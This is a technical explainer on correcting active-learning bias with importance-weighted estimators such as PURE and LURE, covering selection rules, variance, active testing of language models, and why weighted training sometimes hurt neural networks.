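Farquhar and colleagues derive this bias, which follows from the definition of $a_m$. An ignored item is never drawn, so its loss never becomes known, and the estimators in effect treat that loss as zero. In the four-item pool, the expected estimate is 0.275 if the learner ignores one easy item and 0.075 if it ignores the hard item. The second estimate is lower than the loss of any item in the pool. If losses cannot be negative, this bias never makes the estimate too high, whereas the unweighted average usually overestimates the loss.

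The bias may be tolerable if the ignored items have very low losses. For example, if they are half the pool and their mean loss is 0.01, the estimate is too low by only 0.005. But a learner usually ignores items because its model is confident about them, so the estimate would omit confident errors, such as the white dogs.

A rule that always takes the top-scoring item is the extreme case, because at each draw it selects that item with probability 1 and every other item with probability 0. Suppose such a rule labels 100 items from a pool of 10,000 and the model has a loss of 0.5 on each. Using a probability of 1 in either formula gives an estimate of about 0.0025.

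### Making a deterministic rule random

A softmax turns scores into probabilities that are all positive. If $s_i$ is the acquisition score of item $i$, then

$$q_m(i) = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_{j\ \text{remaining}} e^{\beta s_j}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ determines how closely selection follows the scores. At $\beta = 0$ every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, and as $\beta$ grows the rule approaches always picking the item with the highest score. The learner in the four-item pool already follows a softmax, in which $\beta s_i$ is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ higher for the hard item than for each easy one, so the hard item is three times as likely to be picked as any one of the easy items.

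In their experiments with digit images, Farquhar and colleagues used BALD scores and set $\beta$ to 10,000. They also tried values between 1,000 and 20,000. High values increased the variance of the estimates, while low values made selection almost uniform. At 10,000, an item is about 22,000 times as likely to be selected as one whose score is 0.001 lower.

A positive probability of selection for every item is not enough in practice. Suppose an item has a one-in-a-billion chance of selection at each draw. Hardly any run will include it, so nearly every estimate will be too low, and the rare run that does include it will produce an enormous one. The estimates are correct on average over all runs, but a developer has only one run. The proofs that PURE and LURE are consistent therefore require every remaining item's probability to be at least some fixed fraction of $1/N$.

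Occasional uniform draws guarantee such a minimum. With probability $\varepsilon$ the learner selects uniformly from the remaining items, and otherwise it follows its usual rule. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do this with a rule that is already random, so the selection probability becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q_m(i) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N-m+1}.$$

No ordinary weight $w_m$ can then exceed $1/\varepsilon$. The method also works with a deterministic rule, where $q_m$ is 1 for the top-scoring item and 0 for the rest. Farquhar and colleagues tried this version on their straight-line example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and got broadly the same results as with their original selection rule.

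However, a deterministic rule with a few uniform draws leaves the weights very uneven. With a pool of 1,000 items, 100 labels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 90 of the labels come from the deterministic rule and together have only about 5% of the total LURE weight. The ten or so labels from uniform draws have about 95%. Unless the top-scoring items account for much of the pool's total loss, the estimate is no more accurate than an average over roughly ten random labels. A softmax with a moderate $\beta$ and a small uniform component seems a better choice, because its probabilities, and so its weights, change gradually with the score.

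Farquhar and colleagues observe that estimates of scores such as BALD are often so noisy that selection is already partly random. This randomness is not enough for weighting, because nobody knows the probabilities it produces. A learner that draws from a softmax of the noisy scores can record the probabilities given by those particular scores, and the proof holds whatever the noise was.

### Selecting a whole batch

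Neural-network learners usually score the pool once and then request a batch of $K$ labels. If they take the $K$ highest scores, no usable weights exist. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a random alternative in which the learner adds independent noise to every score and takes the $K$ highest totals. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale $1/\beta$, the batch, ordered by noisy score, has exactly the same distribution as $K$ successive softmax draws without replacement.

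To use LURE, the learner must still compute the selection probability at each position. *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) gives the probability of an ordered batch as a product of one factor per item, where each denominator excludes the items already drawn. LURE uses these factors separately. If the learner in the four-item pool selects both items as one batch, with the hard item first, the factors are 1/2 and 1/3, as in the calculation above. The scores stay the same within a batch, so the factors take little computation. Using the first denominator for the whole batch would give wrong probabilities, and the error would be largest when a few items hold most of the probability.

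The order of the noisy scores also matters, and a system that stores a batch as an unordered set loses it. Murthy's estimator doesn't need the order because it averages over all the orders that could have produced the same set. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, but Kool and colleagues give an efficient way to compute the probabilities the estimator needs. In the four-item pool, the average is 0.3375 for any sample that includes the hard item and 0.15 for any other, with a standard deviation of 0.075, marginally below LURE's. The method suits a single batch with fixed scores. Across several batches, a different order could have led to a different model and different later scores, which the learner never computed.

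Kirsch and colleagues propose two distributions besides the softmax. The first makes the probability proportional to a power of the score. An item with a score of zero is then never selected, which biases the estimate unless that item's loss is also zero. The second uses only the item's rank and makes the probability proportional to $1/\text{rank}^\beta$, which is always positive. With $\beta = 1$ and a pool of 10,000, the lowest-ranked item has an ordinary weight of about 9.8 at the first draw, so this rule limits the weights without a separate uniform component. For the other rules, a developer can mix in the uniform component before drawing the batch, then add Gumbel noise of scale 1 to the logarithms of the mixed probabilities.

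Scores go out of date within a batch, because each new label would have changed the model. Kirsch and colleagues found that the current ranking of candidates agrees less with later rankings as labels accumulate. This makes selection less efficient but does not bias PURE or LURE, because the recorded probabilities are still the ones the learner used. It also weakens the case for taking the top $K$, which assumes the ranking will not change. In their image experiments, random batches generally did better than the top $K$. Selecting 100 items from a pool of 10,000 took 0.2 seconds with either method, while BatchBALD, which scores the items of a batch jointly, took about an hour and a half.

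## How accurate are corrected estimates, and what do they achieve in model evaluation?

Because PURE and LURE are unbiased, the likely error of an estimate depends only on its variance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE's variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat R_{\text{LURE}}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\ell]}{N} + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(w_m\,\ell_{I_m}\mid \text{pool, earlier draws})\big].$$

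The term $\mathrm{Var}[\ell]/N$ arises because the pool is itself a sample of the population. The sum arises because the learner labels only part of the pool. It is usually larger by a factor of about $N/M$, so with a small budget it accounts for nearly all the variance. For a single draw from the full pool, the variance of the weighted loss is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w\,\ell_I) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\ell_i^2}{q_i} - \bar\ell^{\,2}.$$

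Each item adds its squared loss divided by its selection probability to the variance of the corrected estimate. A high loss therefore increases the variance only a little if the learner is likely to select the item, but a lot if it is not.

The pool again contains one million hard items (loss 0.9) and three million easy ones (loss 0.1), so its mean loss is 0.3. Labeling 100 items uses up only a tiny fraction of either kind, so LURE is almost equal to the average of the weighted losses. Every estimate in the table is unbiased.

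| Share of draws that go to hard items | Weighted loss of a hard item | Weighted loss of an easy item | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.5 | 0.076 | 0.223 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.079 | 0.096 |
| 25% (uniform) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.237 | 1.5 | 0.028 |

A learner that avoids hard items produces estimates several times noisier than those from random sampling. Favouring hard items reduces the noise, up to a point.

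Farquhar and colleagues saw both effects. In their straight-line example, the corrected estimates were unbiased but varied widely, because the learner tended to select isolated points whether or not their losses were high. On the handwritten digits, where high BALD scores tended to go with high losses, the corrected estimates varied no more than the unweighted average, and sometimes less.

### Effective sample size

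The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision as a number of labels. Survey statisticians usually compute it from the weights alone:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_m v_m\big)^2}{\sum_m v_m^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of labels when all the weights are equal. Suppose 99 labels have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50. The weights add up to 99.5 and their squares to 2,524.75, so the effective sample size is $99.5^2/2524.75 \approx 3.9$. The estimate from these 100 labels is about as precise as one from four equally weighted labels. If the other 99 losses are all 0.1, raising the heavily weighted item's loss from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.50.

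This formula ignores the losses, so it can give too low a count. When 75% of the draws in the table go to hard items, the weights are 1/3 and 3, and the formula gives about 43 effective labels out of 100, even though the estimate has no error. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) avoids this problem by defining the effective number of labels as the number uniform sampling would need to reach the same variance. By that measure, 100 labels are equivalent to about 530 random ones when half the draws go to hard items, and to between two and three when only 1% do.

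### The optimal selection rule

The zero in the table illustrates a theorem of Farquhar and colleagues. If no loss is negative and the learner selects each remaining item with probability proportional to its loss, PURE and LURE equal the pool's mean loss exactly, after any number of labels. To see why, let $S_m$ be the sum of the losses that remain before draw $m$. The selection probability is then $q_m(i) = \ell_i/S_m$, and the weighted loss is

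$$w_m\,\ell_{I_m} = \frac{\ell_{I_m}}{N\,\ell_{I_m}/S_m} = \frac{S_m}{N},$$

whichever item the learner draws. This is precisely what the remaining items contribute to the pool mean. Adding back the known losses gives $a_m = \bar\ell$ at every draw, and both estimators are averages of these terms.

Nobody can follow this rule, because the probabilities depend on the losses of items that have no labels yet. The first denominator $S_m$, divided by $N$, is the pool's mean loss, which is the quantity being estimated. A learner can only predict the losses, and where labels are noisy, even a perfect model of the labels can't predict each loss exactly.

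Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that the learner should use such predictions to sample in proportion to the root mean square of the possible losses, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\ell_i^2]}$, instead of the expected loss. For a loss that counts errors, this is the square root of the error probability. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of error on half of a large pool and a 50% chance on the other half. Under uniform sampling, a single weighted loss has a variance of 0.190. Sampling in proportion to the exact error probabilities gives the same variance, as it always does for error counts. Sampling in proportion to their square roots reduces it to 0.098. This rule selects an item from the uncertain half seven times as often as one from the confident half, compared with fifty times under the exact probabilities, so the rare confident errors get moderate weights.

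The optimal rule also depends on what the labels are for. In *Optimal sampling in unbiased active learning*, Imberg, Jonasson and Axelson-Fisk studied which probabilities are best when the weighted sample is used for training, where the precision of the trained model matters rather than that of its average loss. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) derive a rule for a related problem, estimating one regression coefficient with help from a predictive model. Their rule makes the selection probability proportional to the typical size of the prediction error multiplied by the input's leverage on that coefficient. For the slope of a straight line, the leverage is proportional to the input's distance from the average input, so a label exactly at the average does not help estimate the slope, however uncertain that label is.

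### Limiting large weights

Predictions of the loss can be wrong, so developers need some protection against large weights. They can change the selection probabilities before sampling or change the weights afterward. The table compares the options in the worst case above, where only 1% of the draws go to hard items. A hard item then has a weight of 25 and an easy one about 0.76, and the true mean loss is 0.3.

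| Method, with 100 labels | Expected estimate | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 0.30 | 0.223 |
| Weights clipped at 5 | 0.12 | 0.185 |
| Square roots of the weights | 0.13 | 0.174 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.27 | 0.146 |
| Selection probabilities flattened by a square root | 0.30 | 0.092 |
| Half of the draws uniform | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| All draws uniform | 0.30 | 0.035 |

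Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. This removes part of what the clipped items should contribute to the estimate, so the bias is always downwards if losses cannot be negative. Here the hard items should contribute 0.225, and cutting their weight from 25 to 5 removes four fifths of that. More labels do not reduce this bias unless the limit rises with the sample size.

Flattening raises each importance weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives the fully weighted estimate, and a power of 0 gives the unweighted average, with all of its active learning bias. Powers in between reduce variance but leave some bias, which persists however many labels there are.

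Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of the number of labels. The estimate therefore stays within the range of the observed losses, whereas a fully weighted average in this example can be 0.076, which is lower than the loss of any item. The numerator and denominator are both random, so their ratio is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the number of labels grows.

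Changing the selection probabilities causes no bias, provided the learner records the new probabilities and uses them in the weights. The learner can mix in uniform draws, as described for LURE, or raise the probabilities to a power and rescale them. It has to make either change before labelling, and it loses some precision when the scores are good. If the learner would otherwise have followed the perfect rule, making half of its draws uniform raises the standard deviation from 0 to 0.015, which is still less than half of the 0.035 for random sampling. That loss seems acceptable for avoiding the result in the top row of the table.

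### Evaluating a model that is already trained

Evaluating a finished model involves no overfitting bias, because training ends before anyone collects the test labels. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend LURE for evaluation with far fewer reservations than for training.

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) turned this observation into a method. Researchers had already used importance sampling to evaluate models. Kossen and colleagues added a selection rule that learns from each new test label and used LURE to account for sampling without replacement. They consider the bias from active selection much more harmful in testing than in training, because in testing the estimate is the result the developer wants.

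A model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to its losses, because it is low on confident errors. Active testing therefore predicts labels with a second model, the surrogate, and selects items in proportion to the loss that the surrogate expects the tested model to have. For squared error, this expected loss is

$$\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{surrogate}}[y]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{surrogate}}[y],$$

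that is, the squared disagreement between the two models plus the surrogate's uncertainty about the label. When a model acts as its own surrogate, the first term vanishes.

A surrogate can help to find the classifier's confident mistakes, such as those on the white dogs. The classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.01, so its own probabilities imply an expected logarithmic loss of only 0.056. If a surrogate gives the true class a probability of 0.6, the classifier's expected loss rises to 2.77, and such a photograph becomes about 50 times as likely to be chosen. To make the surrogate's mistakes differ from the tested model's, Kossen and colleagues suggest using an ensemble or another type of model (random forests helped to evaluate neural networks) and retraining it on the test labels as they arrive. None of these choices biases LURE. Developers can also reuse the labels to evaluate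 another fixed model, but the estimate may be noisy because the learner chose them to target the first model's errors.

To estimate classification accuracy, Kossen and colleagues select points in proportion to the surrogate's estimate of the error probability. By the calculation above, this would be no better than random sampling even if the surrogate were perfect, so it is better to select in proportion to the square root of that estimate.

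### Active testing of large language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much computation when the tested model is a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, removed most of this computation. Their surrogate is an ordinary language model with a few randomly chosen labelled examples in its prompt. It stays fixed, so it processes the pool only once, and it can be much smaller than the tested model. The learner can also select items by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, and then the tested model needs to answer only those items.

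Their main experiment tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of film reviews. The pools held 2,200 to 10,000 items, the budgets ran up to 400 labels, and the loss was logarithmic. Active testing typically reduced the estimation error, measured as a median squared error, by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling, and the median reduction was 32%. If that error falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, the median reduction is equivalent to having nearly one and a half times as many randomly chosen labels. The smaller model worked well as a surrogate for the larger one.

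Active testing did very poorly on the film reviews when the 70-billion-parameter model was both surrogate and tested model, because some of the reviews were mislabelled. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model's loss exceeded 5, meaning it gave the recorded label a probability below 1%, three quarters had the wrong label. The surrogate made similar predictions and so gave a low estimate of the loss on these reviews. They therefore had small selection probabilities but very large losses, which greatly increased the variance of the corrected estimate. Removing all 136 reviews with a loss above 3 solved the problem, but finding them required labels for the whole pool, which a developer who needs active testing does not have. The problem did not occur on the same data with the smaller surrogate, which gave the right answers lower probabilities.

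Berrada and colleagues also tried to measure the accuracy of the estimate from a single run, using a bootstrap. They resample the weighted losses many times, with replacement, and measure how much the average varies. This method has no theoretical guarantee here, because the losses are not independent. In their tests, nominal 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs after the first 100 labels. The bootstrap cannot account for items that the sample has missed. In the example where 1% of draws go to hard items, 37% of samples of 100 contain no hard item. All the weighted losses are then identical, so the bootstrap gives an error of zero, even though the estimate is 0.076 instead of 0.3.

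Classification is a limited test because language models mostly write longer answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method of Berrada and colleagues to such answers in two ways. With 100 labels, neither version beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. One version scored each item by the surrogate's average uncertainty about the next word or word fragment. This score rises when there are many ways to phrase the same answer, whether or not the question is hard. The other used semantic entropy, which groups a surrogate's answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Liu and colleagues attribute this second version's failure to items where the surrogate is sure and the tested model is not, because their small selection probabilities produce weights that dominate the estimate.

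Their own method gives each item's weight much less room to vary. It has four steps.

1. A small surrogate answers every question ten times, and the learner computes the semantic entropy of the answers.
2. The learner divides the pool into five groups, or strata. One contains the questions on which all ten answers agree, and the others divide the rest by entropy.
3. It assigns more labels to strata where the loss probably varies more, and draws uniformly within each stratum.
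4. It averages the losses within each stratum and combines these averages in proportion to the strata's sizes.

This estimate is unbiased for any division into strata, as long as each stratum gets at least one label. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the best number of labels for stratum $h$ is proportional to $N_h\sigma_h$, where $N_h$ is its size and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviation of its losses. Since $\sigma_h$ is unknown, Liu and colleagues use

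$$m_h \propto N_h\Big(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\Big),$$

where $p_h$ is the average share of the surrogate's ten answers that agree with its most common one. The square root is at most 0.5, so the sampling rate in one stratum is at most about 1.7 times the rate in another. If the scores were worthless and losses varied equally in all strata, this allocation would increase the variance by no more than about 7%.

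The gains are also modest. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than under random sampling. The method matched random sampling's error with 15% to 28% fewer labels, or 22.9% fewer on average. For example, when GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was evaluated on a set of graduate-level science questions with a smaller version as the surrogate, 22 labels gave the same error as 30 randomly sampled ones. In a separate comparison on one benchmark, the average error was 83.7% of random sampling's with the surrogate's estimates of $\sigma_h$ and 82.8% with the true values. Using the estimates therefore added very little error, and a better division into strata would probably help more than a better allocation.

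These results show that a surrogate's confidence can't be trusted much without a limit on the weights. LURE may still suit long answers, because its weights are only as extreme as the selection probabilities, and mixing in enough uniform draws would keep them within a similar range.

### Adding a prediction for every item

LURE uses the surrogate's predictions only to choose which items to label. An estimator could instead use them to fill in the losses of unlabeled items, as *Active Surrogate Estimators* proposed, but all the surrogate's mistakes would then carry over into the result. Berrada and colleagues found this approach mostly much worse than LURE. They kept their surrogates fixed, so new labels had no effect on the surrogate-based estimates.

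Active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès introduced, uses a prediction for every item and corrects the predictions with weighted labels. A model predicts $\hat y_i$ for each of $n$ items. As in IWAL, the learner requests each label $y_i$ with probability $p_i$, and $Q_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. The estimate of the average label is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\hat y_i + \frac{Q_i}{p_i}\,(y_i - \hat y_i)\Big).$$

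The weight applies only to the residual, the difference between the label and its prediction. On average, the weighted residuals cancel the predictions' errors, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. Its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathbb{E}\Big[(y-\hat y)^2\Big(\frac{1}{p}-1\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

An item with an accurate prediction adds almost nothing to the second term, even if its selection probability $p_i$ is tiny. The best $p_i$ is proportional to the root mean square of the item's residual.

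Suppose a polling organisation has 10,000 people on file, half of whom approve of a candidate, and can afford to ask about 500. Asking 500 people at random gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If a model predicts each person's answer and is wrong about 10% of them, adding its predictions to the estimate reduces this to 1.5 points. Suppose also that the wrong predictions all fall in an identifiable fifth of the people, for whom the model does no better than chance. Asking each of them with probability 0.2 and everyone else with probability 0.0125 uses the same budget and reduces the standard deviation to 0.8 points. But if the model is also wrong about 1% of the people whose answers it predicts with high confidence, the standard deviation rises to 1.1 points. These confident errors affect only 0.8% of the file but add more variance than all the errors in the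 uncertain fifth, because each has a weight of 80.

In experiments on public opinion, census and protein data, Zrnic and Candès's method at best saved more than 80% of the labels that classical random sampling without predictions would need. Much of such a saving can come from the predictions, so they also compared their method with prediction-powered inference, which uses the same predictions but samples items uniformly. This comparison isolates the effect of choosing which items to label.

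Ashouritaklimi and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's loss by extending LURE with a correction from predicted labels. Let $\lambda$ be the factor that scales this correction, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the correction term and LURE's estimate. The best $\lambda$ removes a fraction $\rho^2$ of the variance, or 64% when $\rho = 0.8$, but a bad choice can increase the variance. When predicted and true losses vary on a similar scale, $\lambda = 1$ reduces the variance only if $\rho$ is above one half, and $\lambda = 1/2$ only if $\rho$ is above one quarter. The rule for selecting items must also change, because an item with a high but predictable loss no longer needs a label. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues report more accurate estimates than with existing methods on tables of numerical data and on images.

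Developers can also choose which inputs get an automatic prediction, which matters when even these predictions cost money. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) gives an unbiased estimator for this. The estimator multiplies the whole bracket in the formula for $\hat\theta$ by an importance weight for the input and keeps the separate weight on the residual. The paper derives the optimal distribution of inputs but leaves experiments on it to future work.

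### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

Zrnic and Candès mix their selection rule with uniform sampling to guard against confident errors. They tune the mixture on past data if they have it. If they don't, and labels arrive sequentially, they give uniform sampling a weight of one half. Li and colleagues found that unreliable scores can still make active selection worse than uniform sampling, and set out to choose the mixture systematically.

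The method labels an initial batch of items and uses it to estimate how large the prediction error is for each kind of input. From a range of selection rules between active and uniform sampling, all with the same expected number of labels, it then picks the one with the lowest estimated variance. If the error estimates become accurate as the sample grows, the chosen rule is asymptotically at least as good as either active or uniform sampling. In tests of the method on survey data, flattening the active probabilities with an exponent worked better than mixing in uniform draws.

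This procedure is circular if the active rule is proportional to the estimated errors, because the rule will always look optimal when judged by those same estimates, however wrong they are. Li and colleagues therefore minimise the largest variance that could result if the error estimates were off by a limited amount. The worse the estimates might be, the closer the chosen rule is to uniform sampling. On opinion surveys, census records and three text annotation tasks, the method was essentially never worse than uniform sampling or the active rule. In the text tasks, the scores were a language model's stated confidence, which was often too high, and following them directly gave very wide confidence intervals. The protection depends on the assumed limit on the error, which Li and colleagues set by cross-validation and describe as a sensitive choice.

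Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, question whether active selection contributes much. They ran Zrnic and Candès's code on the same election survey and varied only the mixture of uniform and active sampling. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the default half-and-half rule. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, it was about as good and often better. They also prove that a learner that tunes its selection probability to minimise a bound on the error ends up using the highest probability the budget allows. But this learner sets the probability before it looks at the current item, so it can't favour uncertain items, and the theorem has little bearing on selection based on good scores. The experiments are stronger evidence, and they suggest that nearly all of the benefit in those tasks came from the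 predictions.

### Statistics on pairs

Some quantities are computed by comparing items two at a time. Examples are the average difference between two randomly chosen people's incomes, which is one measure of income inequality, and Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how often two rankings agree on the order of a pair. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends active statistical inference to such quantities. The annotator still labels single items, unlike in preference data, where one label covers a pair.

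A pair contributes its true value only if both items have labels, so its weight is the product of the items' inverse selection probabilities. If each item has a selection probability of 0.05, the pair's weight is 400, compared with 20 for a single item. To control the variance, Wang and colleagues divide by the sum of the pairs' weights, which makes the estimate only asymptotically unbiased. They also mix 30% uniform sampling into the selection rule, so no item's probability falls below 30% of its value under uniform sampling.

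Selection should now depend on how much a prediction error changes an item's average comparison with all the others, rather than on the size of the error alone. When measuring income inequality, a small error in the predicted income of someone near the median barely changes their average difference from everyone else, because it moves them closer to about as many people as it moves them away from. The same error for someone at the top changes that average by almost the full size of the error.

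For income inequality in US census data, the method needed roughly 60% fewer labels than random sampling without predictions. In two other applications, a change in blood measurements around surgery and the ranking of news articles by political leaning, it needed about 20% fewer labels than random sampling without predictions and about 10% fewer than uniform sampling with predictions.

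## Why did correcting the bias make some neural networks worse?

Weights that remove active learning bias can make the evaluation of a finished model more accurate, but they don't always improve training. In 2021, Farquhar and colleagues found that weighted training improved straight-line fits but left small neural networks no better and often slightly worse. They attribute this to overfitting, which pushes the training loss in the opposite direction from active selection. A later experiment by Murray and colleagues casts doubt on this explanation, and a rival one based on variance seems to fit the evidence better.

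### The training experiments

Farquhar and colleagues trained each model three times on the same actively chosen examples, once each with the unweighted average, PURE and LURE as the loss. Because the data were identical, any consistent difference between the models comes from how the loss weights the examples.

The first model was a straight line, fitted using the same curved data and selection rule as in the measurements on fixed models. The true outputs were zero for negative inputs and followed a rising, wavy curve for positive ones, so no line could fit them all. Without weights, the over-sampled outlying points pulled the line away from the best fit. Across 1,000 runs, the weighted lines had a lower error on fresh data than unweighted ones and came close to the lowest achievable error after a few labels.

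The second model, a convolutional Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, learned from the same imbalanced, partly mislabelled MNIST images as the fixed network. The learner began with labels for ten randomly chosen images. At each step it trained a network without importance weights, scored the pool with BALD, and drew one more image to label from a softmax of the scores. After every third label, Farquhar and colleagues trained three new networks on the labels so far, one for each loss, and tested them. The table includes their variations on this experiment.

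| Model and data | Test performance with weighted training |
|---|---|
| Straight line, curved data | Better |
| Bayesian network, imbalanced MNIST | Slightly worse |
| Bayesian network, balanced MNIST | Slightly worse |
| Bayesian network, FashionMNIST | Slightly worse |
| Dropout network, MNIST | About the same |

A dropout network estimates its uncertainty by switching off random units each time it makes a prediction. A smaller Bayesian network, with a single hidden layer of 50 units, gave more variable but broadly similar results. Using a weighted rather than an unweighted network to guide the selection also made almost no difference.

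The harm was small. Farquhar and colleagues describe the effect on imbalanced MNIST as significant for the test loss and slightly larger for accuracy. Individual runs varied so much that the difference is clear only when averaged over 45 runs.

Surprisingly, weighting improved training for linear regression even though it increased the variance of the estimated loss, and it harmed training for the neural network on MNIST even though it reduced that variance.

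The network results are harder to interpret because each run used 1,000 labelled validation images, in addition to the labels chosen for training, to decide when to stop training. A developer with 1,000 randomly chosen labelled images would normally train on them, and without this validation set the networks might have overfitted more.

The test images may also have had different class proportions from the pool. Farquhar and colleagues describe changing the proportions only in the training images, so that zeros made up 35% of the data and nines about 0.35%. If the test set kept its roughly equal classes, a learner that selected rare digits more often would have made its training data more like the test set, and the weights would have undone this. But weighting also made results slightly worse on balanced MNIST, so a mismatch in class proportions cannot be the whole explanation.

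### Two errors with opposite signs

Farquhar and colleagues attribute the harm to removing active learning bias when it was offsetting overfitting bias. Suppose a trained network has a population risk of 0.80. Its average loss on its training examples, weighted to remove the effect of selection, is only 0.50 because it has partly memorised them. The unweighted average is 0.75 because the learner chose many hard examples, on which the network still does relatively badly. Correcting only for selection therefore moves the training loss from 0.75 to 0.50, further from the risk.

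What the correction does should then depend on the relative size of the two biases.

- If active learning bias is much larger than overfitting bias, removing it reduces the total error. This is most likely for a model too simple to overfit much.
- If active learning bias is much smaller, removing it makes little difference, because the model has overfitted badly either way.
- If they are of similar size and opposite sign, removing active learning bias removes something useful.

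The measurements roughly match these cases. For the line, overfitting bias was small compared with active learning bias. For the Bayesian network on MNIST, the two were similar in size and opposite in sign. On FashionMNIST, overfitting bias was much larger. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that active selection limits overfitting, acting as "an ad hoc form of regularization". They suggest this helps explain why active learning has worked for neural networks despite its biased loss.

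They also offer five rules of thumb.

1. LURE compares better with the unweighted average when selection probabilities are closer to proportional to the losses.
2. LURE is more likely to help when the model is less likely to overfit.
3. The correction has more effect on highly imbalanced data, because the unweighted average gives too much influence to rare examples that the learner favours.
4. The correction matters less when the pool does not represent the data on which the model will be used, because that mismatch probably causes a larger error.
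5. For evaluating a finished model, LURE costs little and usually helps.

The fifth rule has held up best. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues still built on LURE for evaluation in 2026, and their estimates became biased when they left out its weights. The first rule is less useful for training than it sounds, because it concerns the accuracy of the estimated loss. On MNIST, weighting made that estimate more accurate, but training on the weighted loss produced a worse network.

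### Would cancellation change the trained model?

The cancellation account has a gap. Training depends only on which model has the lowest loss, and two errors can cancel in the value of the loss without changing which model that is.

Suppose training must choose between a simple network with a risk of 0.50 and a flexible one with a risk of 0.60. Overfitting lowers their training losses to 0.45 and 0.40, so training picks the flexible network despite its higher risk. If active selection adds 0.20 to both losses, the flexible network's loss rises to 0.60, which equals its risk because the two biases cancel. But the simple network's loss rises to 0.65, so training still picks the flexible one. Active selection changes the choice only if it adds over 0.05 more to the flexible network's loss than to the simple one's. To act as a regulariser, it must add more to the losses of networks that overfit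 more, and the overall size of the two biases does not show whether it does.

It is also unclear that the two measured biases meet in the same network. For parameters $\theta^*$ that result from training, the total gap between risk and unweighted training loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$r(\theta^*) - \tilde R(\theta^*) = \big[r(\theta^*) - \hat R_{\text{LURE}}(\theta^*)\big] + \big[\hat R_{\text{LURE}}(\theta^*) - \tilde R(\theta^*)\big].$$

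The first bracket is overfitting bias as Farquhar and colleagues define it. The second, which would have to cancel the first, is the effect of selection on this network's training loss. Farquhar and colleagues instead measured the effect of selection on fresh test images for the separate, frozen network.

These quantities can differ greatly. If a network has memorised its labels, with a loss of almost zero on every training example, its weighted and unweighted training losses are both almost zero. The second bracket is then almost zero too, however large the bias on fresh images. Cancellation therefore requires a network that still makes sizeable errors on the hard examples in its training set. The Bayesian networks may well have made such errors, because early stopping and noisy parameters both prevent a perfect fit, but comparing the two biases does not show that they did.

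The FashionMNIST results fit the account least well. Overfitting bias was much larger than active learning bias, so weighting should have made no difference, yet the weighted networks did slightly worse. If active selection limits overfitting, removing its effect by weighting should also make overfitting worse, but Farquhar and colleagues report that the networks trained without weights had the larger overfitting bias.

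### A network that overfits less

If overfitting explains the harm, a neural network that overfits little should benefit from the weights, as the line did. Murray and colleagues tested this with depth uncertainty networks, which make a prediction from every layer and average these predictions according to how probable each depth is, given the data. Early layers produce simpler functions, so the network can rely on them while labels are scarce and shift towards deeper layers as labels accumulate.

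Murray and colleagues used nine standard regression datasets of 308 to 45,730 rows, with tasks such as predicting house prices or the strength of concrete. They tested depth uncertainty networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units and, for comparison, dropout networks with three hidden layers. They repeated each experiment 40 times, or 30 times for the largest dataset.

As expected, the depth uncertainty networks generally overfitted less than the dropout networks. But weighted training either had no effect on their test loss or made it worse, according to Murray (2021) in *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning*, the master's thesis behind the paper. The weights also made little difference to dropout networks on most datasets, although they helped on a yacht dataset and hurt on a protein dataset.

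Murray then tried to reduce overfitting further by using a prior that made each additional layer one twentieth as probable. The networks shifted towards shallower layers, but their overfitting bias and test loss hardly changed, and weighted training still didn't help.

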